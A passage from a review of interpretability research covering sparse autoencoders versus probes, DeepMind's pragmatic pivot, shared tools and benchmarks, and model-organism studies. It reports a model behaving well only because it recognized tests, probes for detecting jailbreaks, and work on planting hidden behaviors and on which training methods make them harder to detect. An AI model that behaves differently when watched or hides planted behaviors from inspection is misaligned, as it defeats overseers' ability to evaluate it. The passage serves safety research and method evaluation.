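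The same researchers also tested variants on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three leading variants recovered 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered the most features, at 43%. Since TopK also depended more on the seed in another study, a researcher choosing a variant would have to decide which result matters more.

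### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported testing whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text to be repeated in capitals.

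The team expected autoencoders to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier that uses a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

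A probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information the probe needed. Autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that autoencoders did not consistently beat simple methods at detecting known concepts. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline. The two studies are not fully independent because they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

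Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it, though they did not call the method useless. In late 2025 the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favor of narrower problems with measurable results. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of entries, because nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant for anything else. It also admitted to a bias toward "fancy" techniques.

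In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on tasks connected to safety, using an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in the company's existing tests, but only because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique.

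### The debate in late 2026

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) presents the main defence of autoencoders. It argues that the negative results all concern known concepts, while the method is useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a danger no one has imagined.

DeepMind's team largely agreed. It credited autoencoders with helping researchers to discover that models plan ahead and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Finding the hidden goal is a fair test of discovery, because the organisers knew the goal and the searchers didn't. But claims about discovery also need baselines, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods were about as good as autoencoders at revealing accidental patterns in a dataset. Peng and colleagues also drew their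 distinction after seeing the results, so it would be more convincing if it predicted the outcome of new tests.

Lamsiyah and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. In studies of text classification, autoencoders beat a baseline that used only the last word's activations, but their advantage shrank when researchers added baselines that combined activations from the whole text. In a test of making Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language, a simple method working directly on the activations scored 84.5, while its autoencoder version scored 42.3. But the two methods were applied to different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

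Researchers have kept using the method. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on several stages of a model's training, so that every stage had the same dictionary and differences between random seeds couldn't distort the comparison. They found that a short period of reward-based training in mathematics mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as the breaks between steps. This suggested an explanation for the trained model's higher score, which they tested by strengthening the same features in the original model. Its score under strict formatting rules rose from 5% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%.

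Researchers have also proposed successors to sparse autoencoders. Transcoders imitate what a model component does to its input instead of reconstructing its activations, and crosscoders compare the features of different models. Smith and colleagues doubted that either would transform the field. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* proposed returning to sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best few dictionary entries separately for each input.

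DeepMind's new direction also has critics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging methods against simple baselines favors methods that improve a score over methods that produce understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, or would have got far if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. The DeepMind team conceded that the most important insights may come from open-ended research, but thought that too many interpretability researchers already preferred it.

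So autoencoders went from the field's main hope to one tool among several, though nobody showed that they fail as a way to explore a model. Researchers mainly gave up the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts. In an interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

### Whether rewards for novelty are to blame

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability papers can be accepted for a new method alone, without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Researchers then have little reason to find out whether a method helps anyone.

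A 2025 workshop focused on actionable interpretability, meaning research that helps people decide or do something outside the field. For 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. A study by Mosbach and others found that researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom for changing how people train, design or test models.

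The workshop figure shows that some papers lacked practical use, but not that rewards were the reason. The figure also depends on how many reviewers each paper had. If three reviewers each had an independent 8% chance of making the complaint, about 22% of papers would receive it at least once. Orgad and colleagues also chose a workshop about usefulness, so papers elsewhere may be less actionable. They did not test the claim about acceptance, which would require comparing how a conference treated new methods and applications of similar quality. But they have experience of the field from a dozen or so institutions, so their view of its reviewers deserves some weight.

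They also concede that the rest of machine learning has the same incentives. But they think a new image classifier has to do well on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability has no clear signal of success. If so, rewards for novelty alone can't explain why interpretability has settled on fewer shared tools than deep learning has.

Publication outside conferences further complicates the claim. Anthropic has released much of its work in its own reports, and DeepMind's team announced both its negative results and its change of direction on a forum, where company researchers can post without a conference reviewer's approval. Yet DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders as measured by a score that it later considered uninformative. Conference rules alone can't have caused this, though the team's members may have wanted recognition from other researchers.

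The forum posts also contain some evidence for Orgad and colleagues' view. Smith and colleagues said their negative results were a poor fit for a paper, and their team's earlier update included replications and negative results in material that had not yet met the team's standard for a paper. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that there were surprisingly few negative results about autoencoders on practical tasks. But that paper itself reported negative results, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it.

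### Other explanations

The lack of a correct answer to check methods against is probably a larger obstacle. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores, and Korznikov and colleagues showed how little some of those scores reveal. Single-cell biologists have a similar problem with clusters, and psychologists have it with depression. In all three fields, a researcher whose new method disagrees with the old one can claim to have found something new.

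Interpretability researchers also disagree about what would count as an explanation. Hu and colleagues list neurons, features, circuits, patterns across many neurons and changes over time as possible things to study. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between features that have a clear meaning, features that the model uses and features that are useful for a task. They describe an experiment in which changing a model's activations changed its answer as intended, but through a route that the model doesn't normally use. An engineer who wanted to control the model could call that a success, while a scientist who wanted to know how it works would call it a failure. The two couldn't rely on a single test to decide which method is better.

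The models that researchers study also keep changing. Each sparse autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so even a carefully trained one loses much of its value when people stop using that model. It may not even work for other uses of the same model. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to look at new kinds of model early, while easy discoveries are still available. This gives them a reason to pursue novelty even if referees don't reward it. The advice may be good, but following it leaves less time to compare methods on older models.

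The field is also young. According to Wiblin, the part of it that studies models' internal mechanisms grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. On Zollman's argument, a field should try many approaches at first and narrow them later, and there are signs of narrowing. Researchers have made more comparisons with simple baselines since 2025, and the benchmarks AxBench and MIB now make some of these comparisons easier. But new variants have kept appearing, so it is too early to say that the field is narrowing.

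None of these explanations fully accounts for the delay in comparing autoencoders with probes. Probes were familiar and easy to train, and people could label harmful requests without knowing anything about a model's true concepts. Researchers could have run the comparison that disappointed DeepMind's team in 2025 soon after the first autoencoders appeared, at least on smaller models. Either few people tried it or few published their results.

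Rewards for new methods could have caused this, but so could enthusiasm. Kantamneni and colleagues admitted they had wanted autoencoders to win, and researchers who want a method to win may stop looking for stronger baselines once the method is ahead. Comparing how often company teams and university groups publish tests against strong baselines might help separate the two causes, since company researchers depend less on conference papers but may be just as fond of their methods.

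## Interpretability: the software and tests researchers already share

Interpretability researchers have often changed methods, but many use the same few programs and the same published dictionaries. Most machine learning software is designed for training models, so it is awkward to use for experiments on a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes the TransformerLens library as a key practical tool for such experiments.

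### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

Developers publish most open models through Hugging Face, whose software has separate code for each architecture. The code for GPT-2 calls the model's layers "transformer.h", while the code for Llama calls them "model.layers", as Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp*. A script written to read the fifth layer of one model therefore fails on the other.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, originally rebuilt every supported model inside one program with one set of names, so researchers could write a script once and run it on any of them. But someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and any small difference from the original could introduce errors.

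NNsight instead wraps the original code, so researchers can read or change values while the published model runs. It preserves the model's exact behavior and works with any architecture Hugging Face provides. But it also keeps the inconsistent names, and an update to Hugging Face's software can break an experiment. After one update, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a table of numbers instead of a bundle containing that table. A script that took the first item of the bundle would get the first part of the table, with no error message. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many experiments.

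Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names and runs checks when a model loads. The checks caught the problem with the update on the first day. A fourth library, pyvene, lets researchers specify an intervention, for example which values to replace and with what, and then carries it out.

In April 2026 TransformerLens switched to wrapping models too. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library now supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. Old scripts still run, but its *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove the rebuilt models.

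Researchers who switch to the new version of TransformerLens may get different numbers from the same model. The migration guide explains that the old version rescaled and centered some of a model's weights by default, while the new one leaves them as published unless the user asks for the old processing. Seurat and Scanpy users had a similar problem with default settings, though the TransformerLens guide warns users about it.

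### Who pays for the libraries

Nanda stopped working on TransformerLens some time ago, and Bryce Meyer took over maintaining it. In 2025 Meyer asked for donations on Manifund, a site that funds small projects. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work on the new version and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later reported that he had enough money to work full-time until the end of the year.

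Meyer stepped back in early 2026, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer he had worked with at a previous job, became the library's main maintainer. A successor might have been hard to find if Meyer had not known Larson.

NNsight is the software for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models running on shared computers. The US National Science Foundation gave the project $9 million, according to Northeastern University (2024), which leads it. That is 300 times what Meyer asked for, although much of it presumably pays for computing. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024) describe how users share both the chips and the loaded models. A student can test an experiment on a small model at home and then run the same code on a large one remotely. NDIF limits the publicly funded computers to people with an American affiliation or collaborator,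 but anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware.

Larson reports merging many bug fixes and new models from outside contributors into TransformerLens. The academic improvements to BLAST, by contrast, stayed outside it. One likely reason for the difference is that adding support for a new model would rarely be enough for a paper, so contributors lose little credit by contributing the work to the shared tool.

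Developers continue to release new libraries, but not obviously to get credit for a method. In August 2026 the website Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which it had built from scratch to run its own services. Lin (2026) claims in *Introducing* that it processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's software on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. His team compared its output with that of other engines on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix errors in some of those engines. The company Goodfire modified a program for running models so that it could study Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, in one night. Both groups needed more speed than the common libraries gave them.

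### Dictionaries that few groups can afford to make

A lab that wants to use sparse autoencoders can train its own or download existing ones. Google DeepMind released a large collection, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models, and later Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team made Llama Scope for one of Meta's models, and Alibaba made Qwen Scope for its own models.

Few university groups could replace these collections. In *Methodological disaster zone*, notes on his own satirical song about interpretability, an AxBench co-author estimates that training Gemma Scope again would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing. He bases this on DeepMind's statement that the project used over 20% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. His estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and storing about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

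Neuronpedia lets people browse such dictionaries online. For each feature it shows the texts that activate it most, and users can amplify the feature to see how the model's answers change. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Neuronpedia now holds more than 50 million features and other directions. Of the 40 models on its list, Google made 18 and Alibaba 12.

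Researchers can most easily study whatever these suppliers release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, reports that most evidence about the variants of sparse autoencoders comes from Llama and Gemma models. Nobody has established whether the findings hold for other families. The survey names the two Gemma Scope collections, which both use JumpReLU, as the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion parameters. A researcher who needs a sparse autoencoder for a model of that size will probably use JumpReLU whether or not it suits the question.

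This dependence has begun to weaken. Neuronpedia's list includes dictionaries that individual researchers trained for recent Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models. But companies still decide which models' internals outsiders can study, and the most capable models are mostly closed.

### AxBench: making a model talk about something

Researchers have also built shared tests, and three appeared in 2025. AxBench, from a group at Stanford University, mainly tests steering, or changing a model's activations so that its answers contain a chosen concept. Anthropic had made steering famous by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought up the bridge in every answer.

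In AxBench, a language model judges each answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

and an answer with a zero on any scale scores 0. A model that talks about nothing but the bridge when someone asks for a recipe therefore gets no credit.

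AxBench included prompting among its baselines because the simplest way to make a model mention a concept is to ask it to. It also included fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. According to Orgad and colleagues, the results show that both often beat interpretability methods. AxBench's title says that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) challenged part of this result. A feature that is active on French text will not necessarily make a model write French, so a label based on such texts can mislead people who use the feature for steering. When the paper chose labels by a different method from Neuronpedia's, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. AxBench's result for autoencoders may therefore partly reflect their labels. This is another risk of depending on one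 supplier, since a weakness in shared labels can make a method look worse in everyone's tests. But LoRA is only one of AxBench's baselines, and matching it does not show that autoencoders steer as well as a prompt does.

### SAEBench and MIB

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, scores sparse autoencoders in several ways, including how well they rebuild activations and how well their features pick out known concepts. Barez and colleagues say its results vary by metric. JumpReLU has the best reported reconstruction for a given number of active entries, but improvements on that measure do not reliably make an autoencoder more useful for other tasks. They also note that few comparisons check whether the difference between two variants is larger than the difference between two runs of the same variant with different seeds, so a small lead may be due to chance.

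MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, covers two jobs that previously had no common test. In the first, a method has to find the circuit, or set of components, that produces a behavior. Testers can replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a misleading input and see how much of the behavior survives. One common score is

(result with the circuit − result on the misleading input) / (result on the original input − result on the misleading input)

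Suppose a model favors the right answer by 10 points on the original input and by 2 on the misleading one. If the margin is 8 points when only the circuit keeps its original activations, the score is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behavior. The score can rise well above 1 or fall below 0, so one group has proposed a version that stays between those limits. Researchers are still revising the measure as well as the methods.

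The second part of MIB tests how well methods find where a model keeps a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations hold the first number in an addition problem. She copies them from the prompt "5 + 4" into the model while it works on "3 + 4". If the answer changes from 7 to 9, she has probably found the right place. In MIB's own comparison, the best method was DAS, which uses examples with known answers to learn which directions to swap. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison favors DAS somewhat, because people who use autoencoders for discovery don't have such examples.

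### Whether the tests changed what people did

*Methodological disaster zone* argues that most negative evaluations of autoencoders carried little weight. By its author's account, the field identified with autoencoders from about May 2024 to March 2025, and attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise them, a change he calls "shockingly abrupt". He helped to write one of the neglected evaluations, so he is not neutral, and he gives no figures. DeepMind's team had also tested autoencoders on a practical task, so its report may have persuaded people because of its evidence as well as who wrote it.

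Many people kept trying to steer models with sparse autoencoders after AxBench ranked the method low. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* appeared in November 2026 and cites several other attempts. *Steering LLMs?* at least shows that people who disagreed with AxBench could respond by comparing their method with its baseline, a way of settling arguments that early AI laboratories did not have.

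Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without benchmarks or fixed measures. *Methodological disaster zone* is sympathetic but replies that a field without benchmarks follows fashion. Well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while an outsider with an odd idea has no quick way to show that it works. The paper acknowledges that benchmarks can also tempt people to refine old ideas. It adds that its author's group made AxBench in a few months on a very small budget. If tests are that cheap, researchers can replace them whenever their goals change, but frequent replacement would make it hard to compare this year's methods with last year's.

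### Planting a behavior and asking people to find it

Researchers can get around the lack of known answers by training a model to have a hidden behavior and testing whether a method reveals it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. One group trained models to give clues about a secret word without saying it, and other researchers have tested their methods by checking whether they reveal the word.

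Several methods have done well on tests of whether they can find a behavior planted in a model. But test developers usually plant the behavior by taking a finished model and training it further on a small set of examples that are all about that behavior, which may leave unusually obvious traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, checked this by training the same behaviors into models in different ways. The behaviors were treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever someone mentioned the military. They trained the models on example conversations, made-up documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated material. In a seventh version, they added the behavior to the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which should be closer to how an unwanted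 behavior would arise by accident. They used two base models and produced 61 models in total.

A behavior is easier to find if a model shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same planted behavior showed it at similar rates. They then applied four methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which wasn't told the planted behavior, used the oracle's answers to guess it.

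The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. The version with the behavior mixed into normal training was usually among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by training a clean model on conversations written by one that had the behavior. Oracles revealed the behavior 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. In copies of models trained on pairs of answers, the rate was 5.6%.

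Mixing in unrelated material had no consistent effect on how hard a behavior was to find. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made the behavior harder to find twice, easier twice, and had little effect four times. Earlier work had found that it made behaviors harder to find. The team left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because they gave so little useful signal, although they had helped people uncover a hidden goal in another model.

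Rankings of training methods by how well they hid a planted behavior did not reliably carry over to other behaviors or base models. Szablewski and colleagues did not rank the interpretability methods, and could not easily have done so because some of the scores were on different scales, but their results make such rankings suspect. In the Italian food models, working the behavior into normal training hindered oracles more than it hindered the logit lens, a method that translates a model's intermediate state into likely next words. To use invented numbers, method A might find 60% of behaviors planted with documents while method B finds 50%, but A might find only 10% of those in copied models while B finds 20%. Which method came out ahead on a benchmark would then depend on which kind of model it used.

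The study used harmless behaviors and small models of about a billion parameters, so it can't show how well these methods would find deception in a large model. It still makes sense for benchmark developers to follow its recommendation to plant each behavior in several ways and report how often each model shows it.

### Which layers have converged

Researchers agree most clearly on the software their tools are built on. TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp all now run Hugging Face's versions of models, and the developers of interp-engine check its output against those versions. Neuronpedia reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's library for tracing circuits can also use NNsight, which lets it work with many more models.

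The evidence is weaker for the libraries that researchers use directly. A supporter of Meyer's funding request counted more than 500 public code repositories that depend on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR. The count is evidence of use, but it is from 2025 and doesn't show what share of researchers use the library. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* lists 951 GitHub stars for NNsight, but stars are closer to bookmarks than to a record of use. The most plausible reading is that TransformerLens and NNsight serve much of the academic field, while companies that study the largest models often build their own tools.

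Researchers have converged further on materials, at least for sparse autoencoders. The best evidence is the survey's finding that most results on the variants come from Llama and Gemma models, because it shows which models people studied and not just which ones they could download.

Researchers have not agreed on shared tests. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say the field still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks. Researchers judge autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations, circuits by how much of the model's behavior they preserve, and steering directions by how far they change an answer, although all three can be used to steer a model. Barez and colleagues propose five things to measure for every method, including stability and completeness, but acknowledge that nobody has yet turned the list into a shared benchmark.

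The number of methods is still growing, with help from the shared browser. Posts on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announce Matryoshka autoencoders in April 2025, Anthropic's circuit tracer in June 2025, and autoencoders that translate activations into ordinary sentences in May 2026. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, followed in July 2026, and an improved version in October. As with the main platforms in single-cell biology, a new method can reach many users without replacing an old one. The posts show what the site offered, but not how many people used each method.

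Researchers do not agree on theory either, even for small networks. In 2023 one team explained how a network had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team found gaps in both explanations and proposed a broader one that covered them.
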